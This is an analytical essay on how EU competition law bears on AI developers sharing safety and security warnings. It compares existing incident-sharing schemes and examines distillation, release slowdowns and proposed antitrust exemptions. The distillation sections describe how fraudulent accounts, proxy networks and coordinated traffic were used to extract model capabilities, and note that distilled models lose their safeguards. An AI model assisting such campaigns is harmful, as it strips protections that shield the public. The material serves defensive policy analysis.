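On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Jennifer Homendy chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the crash. She told Congress that several reporting systems already contained accounts of close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport (Homendy, 2026, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*). Some involved the same runway approach, and several described problems that investigators later found, including helicopters flying above the recommended altitude.

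The NTSB had earlier counted 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when an airliner and a helicopter came close to each other near the airport. Homendy said the figures came from a voluntary reporting system that the FAA "could have used any time", according to FlightGlobal. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* concludes that the FAA did not sufficiently analyse the available data or act on it in time.

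The reporters had already reported the problem, so more reports would not have solved it. Somebody also has to look for patterns in the reports and have the authority to act on them. An AI trustee would have no more power over its members' products than NASA has over airports, but it could ask every recipient of a serious warning to confirm within a week that it had checked its own systems. The trustee should accept a yes or no, because a fuller answer might describe a rival's planned safeguard.

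### Chemical companies' incidents

The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, runs the Process Safety Incident Database, which collects incidents that other companies can learn a lot from. CCPS adapted the database from Exxon's internal reporting system (Vaughan and Kelly, *CCPS Process Safety Incident Database (PSID)*).

A company's own administrator must approve each incident before it enters the Process Safety Incident Database (PSID), run by the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS). The system then removes the submitter's identity, and CCPS normally keeps no record of the person or company. *Participation in PSID*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), limits access to CCPS member companies and excludes governments and regulators, which probably makes members more candid. Under AIChE's *Project Scope*,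 each company should submit at least one incident a year. Employees may use what they find only inside their own company, and need written approval from CCPS to discuss it with anyone else.

According to AIChE's *PSID Tutorial*, records in the older part of the database must include a full description, the lessons learned, the changes made, the chemicals and equipment involved, the country and the financial loss. Engineers need most of this to prevent a repeat. But if only one company makes a particular chemical in Belgium, the chemical and the country identify the company, and its competitors can see how much the accident cost.

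The year of the incident is optional. Omitting it makes the company harder to identify, but a competition lawyer then cannot check whether the information is historical. An AI exchange could give the trustee the exact date and show members only whether the incident is more than a year old.

The database held more than 830 incidents from over two decades when its new version launched, according to Powder & Bulk Solids' *7 Chemical Process Safety Resources You Need to Bookmark Now*. That is about 40 a year at most for an international industry. CCPS wants only instructive incidents, so we should expect a modest number, but companies almost certainly withhold some useful ones. The administrator who approves reports works for the company that had the accident, and CCPS, unlike a regulator, cannot waive a penalty in exchange for a report.

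Removing the sender's identity at the start may also leave readers with nobody to ask why a valve failed. NASA handles this better because its analysts can phone the reporter before they remove the name.

### Banks' losses

ORX, an association of financial firms, collects data on operational losses, which are losses from causes such as fraud, failed computer systems and legal mistakes. A bank that has never suffered a large internal fraud cannot estimate from its own records what one would cost. ORX gives members other banks' loss data in return for quarterly submissions in a common format. Members use the data to compare themselves with other banks, plan for possible disasters, and model how much capital they need to absorb losses.

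Requiring banks to contribute data before they can access the pool discourages them from learning about others' losses while hiding their own. The common format matters almost as much, because the figures would be hard to compare if one bank counted a stolen card as fraud and another counted it as a customer refund.

After its first five years, the exchange had 36 institutions and records of 63,554 losses, according to *ORX report rounds up loss events for members*. ORX's *Global Banking Loss Data Service* now reports more than 80 banks and over a million losses, worth more than €500 billion. ORX's *Operational risk loss data exchange* states that only ORX members can use the global service, but most financial firms can subscribe to one of six regional services.

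ORX removes the banks' names, which is enough to conceal who suffered an ordinary loss but not an exceptional one. The average entry is a loss of roughly €500,000, and nobody could tell which of 80 banks lost that amount to a forged cheque. But in 2008 Société Générale announced that it had lost €4.9 billion to unauthorised trading, nearly ten thousand times the average. Any banker would recognise an entry of that size and type without a name.

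Smaller groups also have less to share. ORX's *Global Insurance Loss Data Service*, which began in 2015, has more than 20 insurers and just over 13,000 losses, or around 650 per insurer, compared with about 12,500 per bank in the banking service. The banking service has run for longer, which explains some of the gap.

### Abuse signals between technology companies

The Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against online child sexual exploitation, launched Lantern in 2023 so that companies could connect related activity on their different services. An adult who wants to exploit a child may make contact in an online game and then move the conversation to a messaging app, so each company sees only part of what happens.

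Participants share signals, which can include an offender's contact details. Tech Coalition gives other examples, such as reports of repeated unwanted contact with minors and messages that demand money from them. The signals are stored on ThreatExchange, a platform Meta built. Companies can upload or retrieve them through a web page or directly between computer systems, according to BSR, a consultancy that reviewed the programme's effect on human rights. Before acting on a signal, a company is expected to review it manually and establish that the user has broken the company's own rules.

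Ten companies took part at the time of BSR's review. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern 2025 transparency report* lists 31 participants in 2025, made up of 28 technology companies and three financial institutions, which receive signals but do not send any. Eight of the 31 did not meet the programme's criteria for engagement, so companies do not always participate actively, even in a cause they all support.

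Participants have shared more than two million signals since the launch, nearly half of them in 2025, but the number of signals does not show how well the programme protects children. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024* credits Lantern with action against about 244,000 accounts, web addresses and pieces of abusive material that year. The equivalent total for 2025 was about 77,000, less than a third as many. The reports for the two years may count actions differently, and one large clean-up could have inflated the 2024 figure.

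Outsiders also cannot easily check the signals. A person whose email address is added to Lantern by mistake could come under suspicion at many companies at once, so the manual review is important. BSR recommended stronger quality checks on signals and an advisory board with a range of expertise. It also wanted the Tech Coalition to look into giving independent auditors and trusted researchers access to the database.

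#### GIFCT's hash database

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) began as a project of Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube. A member that finds a terrorist video adds its hash to a shared database, and other members check their users' uploads for matches. When the founders announced the database in 2016, they said each company would apply its own policies to any match.

The database reached 408,000 distinct images, videos and texts in 2024, according to GIFCT (2025). GIFCT's Incident Response Framework also helps members communicate during attacks with a significant online element, such as a livestream by the attacker. GIFCT activated it seven times in 2024 and 14 times in 2025, according to *Our Impact in 2025* (2026).

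Hashes make outside scrutiny even harder than it is for Lantern. A researcher who obtained the whole list could not tell whether an entry represented a recruitment video or a news report about one. An AI exchange that shares hashed prompts would have the same problem, but it could ask each contributor to keep the original prompts for a year so that an independent auditor could check a random sample.

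### The schemes compared

| | NASA's ASRS | ASIAS | AIChE's incident database | ORX banking service | Tech Coalition's Lantern | GIFCT's hash database |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the raw data | NASA, until it destroys the originals | MITRE | CCPS holds the submitted reports | ORX holds the submitted losses | Companies keep their evidence; ThreatExchange stores the signals | Companies keep the content; the database stores hashes |
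| What is removed | Names of people and companies | Names and other identifying details | The submitter's name, company and address | The bank's identity | Little about the suspect, since signals can include personal details | The content itself |
| What members get back | Alerts, studies and a public database | Benchmarks and studies | Searchable accounts of incidents | Anonymous loss data | Signals to investigate | Hashes to match, and help during attacks |
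| How fast | Screening within five working days | Benchmarks online; safety changes can take years | After the company's administrator approves | Quarterly | As companies upload signals | As members add hashes |
| Who may join | Anyone may report | Organisations willing to share data | CCPS member companies, but no regulators | ORX member banks | Eligible technology companies; US financial institutions on a receive-only basis | Technology companies that meet the membership criteria |
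| How much is shared | Over 2.3 million reports since 1976 | Millions of flight records; over 220 operators | More than 830 incidents in over two decades | Over 1 million losses | Over 2 million signals since 2023 | 408,000 items in 2024 |
| Competition law, or the closest rule | Not among its four principles | Not among its six principles, but data is for safety use only | Internal use only | Anonymous exchange | Each company applies its own policies | Each company applies its own policies |

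### Why long survival proves little

No competition authority or court appears to have ruled on any of these schemes under Article 101. Some have run for decades, but that does not prove they are lawful. The British tractor exchange had operated since at least 1975 when the European Commission condemned it in 1992, and the Portuguese banks swapped lending data for more than ten years before they stopped. An authority may leave a scheme alone because it is harmless, because nobody has complained, or because other cases seem more urgent.

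The schemes' own rules offer only limited reassurance about competition risk. NASA describes ASRS as voluntary, confidential, non-punitive and independent, and ASIAS promises to use data only for safety. These principles protect the people and companies that report, and reduce the competition risk mostly as a side effect. For example, a rule against publicly naming an airline does not necessarily prevent a rival that reads its data from working out whose it is.

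ORX and the chemical database are the most useful examples for a competition lawyer, because both give competitors details of individual losses or accidents. Competitors can infer little from a past fraud loss about what a bank will charge next month, and that is a good reason to think the exchange is lawful. They could infer more from a chemical company's account of the changes it made after an explosion, for instance if it closed a production line. Neither comparison settles what a court would decide about AI.

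### What AI developers could copy

AI developers could apply the idea behind ASRS most easily inside their own companies. The FAA can waive penalties because it imposes them, whereas a voluntary exchange has no fines to waive. But a developer can promise not to discipline an engineer who promptly reports an honest mistake, such as leaving a test machine connected to the internet. The engineer may be the only person who knows about a near miss, so without this protection the exchange might never learn of it.

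Members of the exchange could also agree not to use each other's reports in advertising or sales pitches. Otherwise, if a developer reported a break-in, a rival's salespeople might tell customers about it.

Developers could reduce under-reporting by adopting a quarterly deadline like ORX's. Each developer would send the trustee a return every quarter, even if it had nothing to report, and state which test records it had searched. A nil return would show the trustee that the developer had looked, but would not guarantee that nothing had happened. Anthropic's first search, for example, missed its January break-in. The trustee should keep these returns confidential, because the number of tests a developer runs could indicate that a launch is near.

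ASIAS's benchmarks would be harder for AI developers to copy. ASIAS covers more than 220 operators, so an industry norm can conceal any one operator's data fairly well. A norm based on only five AI developers could reveal individual data for the same reasons that small totals do.

Lantern and GIFCT come closest to what AI developers need, because competing technology companies use them to share live signals. An AI exchange could copy much of Lantern's design, including manual review of each signal and receive-only access for organisations with little to contribute. A cloud company that hosts other firms' models might join as a receive-only member. But the exchange should choose a neutral host. Meta develops AI models, so its rivals would have good reason to object if it ran the system that stored their reports.

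The comparison with AI developers is still imperfect. Child sexual abuse is a crime everywhere these companies operate, so they rarely disagree about whether to act. AI developers have more room to disagree, because someone who asks a model to analyse malware may be a legitimate customer.

Lantern and GIFCT also deal mainly with what users do, rather than failures in the participants' own products. The accident and loss schemes are better models for reporting those failures, but their anonymity depends on having many contributors or many similar events. A report of a leaking valve or a forged cheque could have come from dozens of companies. A report of an unreleased AI model breaking into a hospital's network would be easier to trace, like one of Société Générale's €4.9 billion loss, so the trustee should edit it as if it carried the developer's name.

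## When sharing a warning becomes agreeing on a response

Suppose a trustee removes everything commercially sensitive from a warning and sends the rest to five AI developers. Each developer has to decide how to respond, and their engineers will be tempted to decide together. The trustee's editing does not make that discussion lawful, because the developers would go beyond receiving facts and agree on how they will behave.

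### Facts and commitments

EU courts require every firm to decide for itself how to act on the market, though it may watch its rivals and adapt to what they do. Five developers can therefore receive the same list of fraudulent accounts and all close them the same afternoon, provided each has looked at the evidence and made its own decision. If they promised each other beforehand to close the accounts, they have an agreement and may need to justify it.

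The wording of a message often shows whether it has crossed the line:

| Message to rivals | What it does |
|---|---|
| "These 340 accounts used false identities and sent us coordinated traffic" | Reports a fact |
| "We closed them on Monday" | Reports a completed decision, which is usually harmless |
| "From next month we will refuse this company's business" | Announces future conduct |
| "We will refuse it if you do" | Proposes an agreement |
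| "Members' systems will block every account on the list" | Commits everyone in advance |

If the members have agreed to block whatever appears on a list, whoever adds a name to it decides for all of them whom to block. Engineers could easily miss this problem with the last message, because automatic blocking looks like a technical setting.

Many joint decisions are harmless. For example, developers might agree to keep a jailbreak secret for ten days while they all repair their models. This delays public disclosure of the defect but hardly affects competition. Article 101 becomes a concern when developers agree on whom they will serve, what they will sell or when they will launch it.

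If developers share a list of fraudulent accounts and then agree to block those accounts, the agreement needs its own justification, even if sharing the list was lawful. Each developer can already use the list to protect itself. To qualify for an exemption under Article 101(3), the developers must therefore show that agreeing to block the accounts achieves something that deciding separately would not.

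### The distillation disclosures

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, is the hardest case for distinguishing a shared warning from an agreed response. It is often legitimate. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) explains that large developers routinely distil their own models into cheaper ones, and that academics distil other companies' models for research. Distillation is disputed when it breaches the provider's terms of service, usually because the user is building a competing product.

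OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reported such breaches in February 2026 and attributed them to Chinese AI companies. OpenAI wrote to a congressional committee on 12 February, and Google published a threat report the same day. According to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), OpenAI's letter repeated an accusation it had first made against DeepSeek a year earlier.

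The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February. It describes about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude, and names three companies:

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | Evidence Anthropic cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewriting politically sensitive questions | Shared payment methods, synchronised traffic, and request data that led to particular researchers |
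| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Request data, infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounts for less than 1% of the exchanges. Anthropic's evidence looks strong, but outsiders have seen only a summary. In some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms, which suggests that Anthropic had already exchanged information with them. Anthropic also wrote that it was sharing technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and authorities.

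On 6 April, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect distillation that breached their terms. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, but FDD describes the same news as an announcement by the companies.

On 4 June, the Forum's executive director asked Congress for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust law, and said that guidance on distillation would be "especially valuable" (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). In testimony quoted by Just Security, he said members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had "not had a conversation about how to counter it".

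Members have therefore largely limited themselves to sharing facts rather than making commitments. Meserole was discussing American law, but the same limit makes sense under Article 101. The members may even have been too cautious about identification, since indicators are unlikely to be commercially sensitive.

### The security case for acting together

A single developer often cannot detect a distillation campaign. In Anthropic's figures, the average fraudulent account exchanged fewer than 700 messages with Claude, which a busy programmer could easily do. The prompts can also look innocent, such as Anthropic's example of a request for expert data analysis, which becomes suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. If someone splits those accounts evenly among three developers, each developer sees only a third of the activity.

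Blocking alone may achieve little. The companies reach Claude through proxy services, which resell access to several developers' models. Anthropic found one proxy network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and new accounts replaced those Anthropic banned. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A distiller that adapts so quickly can presumably also switch to another developer.

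The consequences could go well beyond the companies' profits. Distillation copies a model's abilities but not its safeguards, so a model that learned from Claude how to find software flaws may do so for anyone who asks. If its developer publishes it for free download, nobody can recall it. Meserole warns that criminals could use such models without worrying about safeguards, and that efforts to protect American infrastructure will fail unless someone also deals with distillation.

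According to Just Security, Meserole testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, and that distillation had helped cut the lead to between four and six months. Defenders can use that lead to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar tools. Losing that much of the lead would be serious, and if one careless developer can undo everyone else's precautions, it is reasonable to want a common response.

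### The competition case against it

The suspected attackers are also competitors, and many of their models are cheaper than American ones or free to run. Free Chinese models save money for the European companies that use them. They also benefit customers who never use them, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have to take the free models into account when they set prices. If the three jointly cut off the developer of such a model, customers could lose some of that benefit.

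The companies that accuse others of distillation also wrote the rule against it, since their own terms of service forbid people to use outputs to build competing models. Unlike a ban on hacking, which protects everyone, this rule mainly protects the companies from competition. If three large suppliers jointly enforced such terms, they could make it harder for any newcomer to catch up, including a European start-up that nobody suspects of threatening national security.

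The safety argument may also be weaker than the companies suggest. Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, considers the evidence of distillation strong but its importance unclear. Distillation cannot copy a whole model, and she thinks it is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies keep up, since their engineers are innovative. If developers respond collectively because they believe Chinese companies owe their success to theft, they could punish real competition.

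Competition lawyers call a joint refusal to deal with a particular firm a collective boycott. The EU judgment closest to the distillation problem is *Slovenská sporiteľňa*, decided by the Court of Justice in 2013. Three Slovak banks had agreed to close the accounts of Akcenta, a Czech company that competed with them in currency exchange and needed bank accounts to do so. One of the banks argued that Akcenta had been operating in Slovakia without the required licence.

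The Court held that this made no difference. Enforcing the law is a job for public authorities, and the banks could have complained to them about Akcenta. The agreement restricted competition by object, and the aim of forcing a competitor to obey the law did not appear to make it indispensable.

AI developers could fairly reply that Akcenta was not deceiving the banks, whereas distillers open accounts under false identities. They could add that no regulator polices distillation, and that suing a company in China for breach of contract may achieve nothing. Those differences help justify closing fraudulent accounts, but they do much less to justify an agreement that nobody will sell to DeepSeek on any terms. Developers can cite security as a reason to pool evidence, but it is a poor basis for deciding together which competitors may be customers.

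### Four steps, from indicators to release dates

#### Sharing indicators: low risk

Indicators carry the lowest risk, because they help each developer search its own records. Distillation indicators need more care than those for phishing or malware. The main sign of distillation is heavy, repetitive use, which is also how some of the best customers behave. Toner warns that many ways of curbing distillation would also flag legitimate activity.

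A sensible standard would require at least two kinds of evidence, such as coordinated traffic and a false identity. High traffic volume alone should never be enough. Each recipient should then check its own records before acting.

An incident report should omit what the suspect seems to be building. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. If Anthropic had described the campaign's targets in full to OpenAI and Google, all three companies could have learned about a competitor's next product. A defender can learn what to look for from a description such as "repeated requests for step-by-step reasoning", which does not set out the suspect's plans.

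#### Sharing the names of suspected customers: moderate risk

An indicator helps a developer find suspicious accounts, but a name identifies a business that the developer might refuse to serve. A mistake also does more damage when developers share names, because a start-up wrongly named to four suppliers could lose access to most of the best models within a week without learning why.

Proxy services make it likely that a report will blame the wrong party. The network Anthropic described mixed distillation with requests from unrelated customers, so a developer that names the proxy also casts suspicion on those customers. Reports should distinguish between the account holder, the reseller and the company the reporter believes is behind the activity, and give a separate level of confidence for each.

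The trustee should check the evidence before it passes on a name, and tell the accused company as soon as doing so would not harm an investigation. A short delay is reasonable, because early notice would let a real distiller destroy evidence. The company should be able to appeal to someone the members did not appoint. If it wins, the trustee must send a correction to everyone who received the name and ask them to confirm they have read it.

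Publishing an accusation is sometimes better than circulating a private list, because the accused company can reply and outsiders can examine the claim. Anthropic made both possible when it publicly named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. But publication does more harm to an innocent company, so it suits only the best-supported accusations.

#### Agreeing to block them: high risk

An agreement to block named companies is the step most likely to resemble the Slovak banks' agreement. Members can usually avoid it by receiving the evidence and deciding separately. To prove that they did, each should keep a short record of:

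- what it received from the exchange and what it found in its own logs;
- which of its terms the account breached;
- who made the decision, and when;
- what other measures it considered, such as a usage limit or an identity check;
- when it will review the decision.

The record should be specific enough to show that the firm thought about its decision. Five files with the same wording, all dated within an hour of each other, would suggest that somebody had circulated the answer. Members must also be free to disagree. If Firm B decides to keep a suspected company as a customer, the exchange should not reduce Firm B's access to warnings or ask it to explain the decision to the other members.

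It helps to block an account for what it did rather than for who owns it. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, citing national security. It can decide on its own to close accounts that evade this policy. Google may have different rules, and the two companies should not use a distillation exchange to align them.

Joint timing is easier to defend when a proxy network spreads its accounts across several developers, because closing them one company at a time gives the operators a chance to move. Each developer could decide independently to close its accounts, then let the trustee set a common hour for closing them. The agreement would cover only the timing, and only for accounts that each developer has already found to be fraudulent. It should end once the operation is over and leave every developer free to accept an honest application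 from the same customer later.

#### Agreeing to delay or limit a release: very high risk

A Just Security article describes the argument for coordinated release limits. Anthropic first gave its Mythos model to a trusted group of partners, who used it to strengthen their defences, and OpenAI did something similar with GPT-5.6 at the US government's request. Limiting access makes both misuse and distillation harder. But if several companies have comparable models, a distiller needs access to only one, so the limits work only if all the companies limit access. The article concedes that such coordination could resemble a restraint on output, which American law may treat as automatically illegal. A proposed US law would protect some of this coordination.

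Article 101 is no more permissive. Its examples of prohibited agreements include those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment", and a joint delay of a better model fits several of those terms. Competition officials will also recognise the argument that nobody can hold back unless everybody does, because it is equally true of a cartel, where a producer that cuts output alone loses sales to the others.

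Public benefits can still justify such a restriction. In its *CECED* decision of 1999, the European Commission exempted an agreement by washing machine manufacturers to stop making and importing their least energy-efficient models, because buyers would save on electricity and the environment would benefit. AI developers could argue that their customers would similarly gain from fewer cyberattacks. The comparison only partly helps them, because they would be withholding their best models rather than their worst, and the number of attacks a three-month delay would prevent is much harder to calculate than an electricity bill.

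As with Firm A's Model 5, it is safer to share the test and let each developer decide how to respond to its own results. A developer that delays should record its reasons before it learns what its rivals plan. If the danger requires every developer to wait, the companies should take the evidence to a public authority that can issue a binding order, because a request from the authority would not protect them under competition law.

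Developers that nevertheless agree to delay a release would need a narrow trigger, an early end date and an independent check that the danger was real. They should also limit the agreement to the dangerous ability, for instance by withholding a model's hacking tools while releasing the rest. These precautions would strengthen a claim to exemption but not make the agreement clearly lawful.

### The talks of September 2026

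On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow development of the most advanced systems so that safety work could catch up. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said publicly the same day that they agreed with him.

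The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies had privately discussed a standards body before the essay appeared. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that they were working on one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

Four subscribers sued on 18 September over what they call a deal to "pace the frontier" (Law360, *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*). They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would reduce the value of paid subscriptions. They do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

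The chief executives supported a slowdown, but the public facts do not show that they agreed on one. Nobody has published a common date, a limit on computing power or a list of models that the companies will withhold. The suit relies on American law, so its outcome will not settle the legal position in Europe.

Under the Horizontal Guidelines, a genuinely public announcement by one firm is generally not a concerted practice. But the European Commission does not rule out a concerted practice when competitors respond with their own announcements, because the replies may be a way of reaching an understanding. An authority would probably see an essay on safety policy as contributing to public debate. It would be more suspicious if one executive announced a six-month pause on condition that competitors joined, and they accepted one by one.

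The executives disagree about whether they need legal protection. Amodei wanted the government to mediate, or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman saw no need to wait for an exemption. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Chris Lehane also thought the companies could coordinate on safety without a waiver, and cited the airline industry as a precedent. Airlines share hazard reports, but that doesn't give them the right to agree to cut flights. Lehane's view is convincing for hazard reports and common tests, but Amodei's caution makes more sense for talks about the pace of AI development.

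The planned standards body raises a different problem because it could exclude competitors. Stan notes that the companies first wanted federal oversight. According to 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the body would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, accredit auditors and define how developers carry out their voluntary safety promises. The founders had not decided who could join. Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first assessments, and some people in the industry feared it would become a barrier to entry.

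Much of this could be lawful, because the Commission considers that a standard does not normally restrict competition if anyone can help write it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply and everyone can use it on fair terms. A shared method for testing whether a model can hack would meet these conditions. But a rule barring members from releasing models that score above a certain level would be compulsory and would determine what they could sell, so it would not qualify.

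The body should also avoid telling members whom to deal with. In 1995 the Commission ruled against a Dutch certification scheme for crane-hire companies that barred certified companies from hiring extra cranes from uncertified ones. An EU court upheld the decision two years later, even though the scheme aimed to guarantee safe and reliable cranes. A rule that forbade cloud companies to host uncertified AI models could face the same objection.

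### The cryptography statement of December 2026

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. Both companies reported them promptly to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

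The statement does not name any algorithms, indicate that either company showed its findings to the other, or mention an agreement to delay a model. The companies must have had some contact to publish a common text, but they could have written it without exchanging methods or test results, perhaps with the government as an intermediary.

Three of its announcements concern future conduct. Both companies are moving their own systems to newer, unaffected cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. They are withholding their methods. They are also strengthening the safeguards on their commercial and internal models so that these will not help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

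The two companies' shared deadline for replacing the encryption in their own systems raises little concern, because customers rarely choose a chatbot on that basis and faster migration makes both services safer. Withholding the methods keeps a dangerous technique from attackers. This could disadvantage other developers if the two companies shared the methods with each other, but nothing in the statement suggests that they did.

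The new safeguards carry more risk under Article 101 because they affect what customers can buy. Some professional cryptographers, who test algorithms by trying to break them, may find that both companies' models now refuse to help. If each company chose its safeguards independently and they only made the announcement together, Article 101 should not be a problem. If they agreed on how strict to be, they would need to explain why separate decisions were not enough. The statement does not show which happened, so each company would be wise to keep a dated record of how it chose its own restrictions.

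## Whether a careful design is enough without a special exemption

A developer that keeps good records and sends its reports through a trustee is much less likely to break competition law, but it could still be sued. Several AI companies and their supporters therefore want a law that exempts some safety and security cooperation from competition law. The debate is mostly American and centres on a bill that members of Congress introduced in July 2026.

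The argument for an exemption has four steps:

1. AI developers are withholding information that would help their rivals stop attacks and accidents.
2. They withhold it mainly because they fear competition law.
3. Well-designed exchanges and official guidance cannot remove that fear.
4. An exemption would remove it without protecting collusion.

### What developers are holding back

In Just Security, Schnabel and Crane make the fullest case for an exemption. They developed a proposal in 2025 through the Law Reform Institute, which Schnabel heads and which then advised the bill's sponsors. They report that employees of leading developers often say off the record that their lawyers' antitrust worries are a central reason for not collaborating more. They also quote a 2024 analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, which predicted that, without guidance or a safe harbour (a rule that protects specified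 conduct), cautious company lawyers were unlikely to allow significant contact between ordinary employees of rival developers.

That prediction has proved partly wrong. Yildirim (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* that the Frontier Model Forum's members now exchange jailbreaks and that OpenAI has also worked directly with two rivals on safety.

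Two gaps remain. Meserole testified that the Forum's members had not discussed how to counter distillation, and companies outside the Forum have fewer ways to share information. Just Security notes that neither SpaceXAI nor any start-up is a member.

The article also reports that the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, believes companies could usefully share account indicators, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts to counter distillation. These are mostly the kinds of data least likely to be commercially sensitive. If developers are withholding them, their customers are losing protection that the law probably already allows. But nobody has published a count of withheld warnings, so the size of the loss is unknown.

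### Fear of the law, and other reasons for silence

American companies have some reason for uncertainty. In late 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors, and they have not replaced them. Schnabel and Crane add that a busy researcher may not bother to ask permission for a phone call if the lawyers need weeks to consider it. Start-ups have fewer lawyers, so getting approval may be even harder for them.

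Companies also have reasons to stay silent that an exemption wouldn't remove. Rivals can use a report of a failed test to win customers, and a shared jailbreak can reveal how a safeguard works. Schnabel and Crane concede that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation, though they consider antitrust fears a central factor. Those fears do not easily explain why SpaceXAI is outside the Forum, since six of its competitors joined under the same law.

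Legal protection does not by itself make companies share data. Participation in the US government's cyber threat-sharing programme fell sharply while the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which gave companies that protection, was in force.

Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI, who supports the new bill, says in the sponsors' press release that companies protected from legal risk would "lose the excuse for staying silent" (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies*, 2026). This argument works even if the lawyers' fears are exaggerated, because an exemption would at least show which companies had other motives for staying silent.

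Fear of the law probably explains why the Forum's members have not discussed countermeasures, since a joint refusal to supply someone is legally dangerous, but it explains much less about indicators. Schnabel, Crane and Meserole all discuss American law, so their evidence doesn't show that Article 101 has stopped anyone in Europe from sharing a warning.

### Whether guidance would be enough

Schnabel and Crane would welcome guidance from the agencies but think it would fall short. A business review letter from the Justice Department often takes months. Registering a joint venture under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act limits the damages companies might owe, but the procedure suits formal contracts better than a quick conversation between researchers. Official guidance also does not bind private plaintiffs, such as the subscribers who sued over an alleged slowdown (AP,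 *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

The complaint about delay is weaker for an exchange with standing rules. Its members can pay for one thorough legal review before an emergency, and their engineers can then send network addresses on an approved form without asking a lawyer each time. FS-ISAC's members have worked roughly this way for years. Delay is a problem when a warning is of a kind nobody foresaw, such as one about a new ability in an unreleased model.

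Many competition specialists also doubt that an exemption is necessary. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of experts whether agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities should be treated as ordinary cooperation or given special legal protection. Most respondents opposed an exemption but thought guidance would be useful. One suggested prompt business review letters and warned that industries have often set anti-competitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred regulating AI development to making any change in antitrust law. At least one was willing to accept an exemption.

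Another respondent worried about letting agencies weigh safety benefits against harm to competition, which the US Supreme Court's 1978 judgment in *National Society of Professional Engineers* may forbid. In that case, engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe structures, and the Court rejected the defence. This concern supports the case for exempting a slowdown, because it suggests that American courts would not accept safety as a justification.

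The Chamber published the answers anonymously, so readers cannot tell whether any of the experts advise AI companies. But named lawyers have reached similar conclusions. Miller, of the law firm Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that AI companies have more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. He points to several existing routes with different degrees of protection and oversight.

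*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposes a structure for safety talks in the meantime. The suspicion is reasonable, because the companies asking for an exemption already lead the market and might find it easier to stay ahead if development slowed. The Trump administration has voiced a similar suspicion. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Even if the companies' motives are selfish, they may still be right that the law is unclear.

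The case for official permission is strongest for a joint slowdown, which is the subject of Amodei's September essay. If Anthropic believes it can slow down safely only when its rivals do the same, it needs an agreement with them, and a trustee or clean team cannot help because the agreement itself restricts competition. Amodei's essay asks the US government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation, in words Yildirim quotes. This request is more cautious than it may sound, because it would bring the government into the talks.

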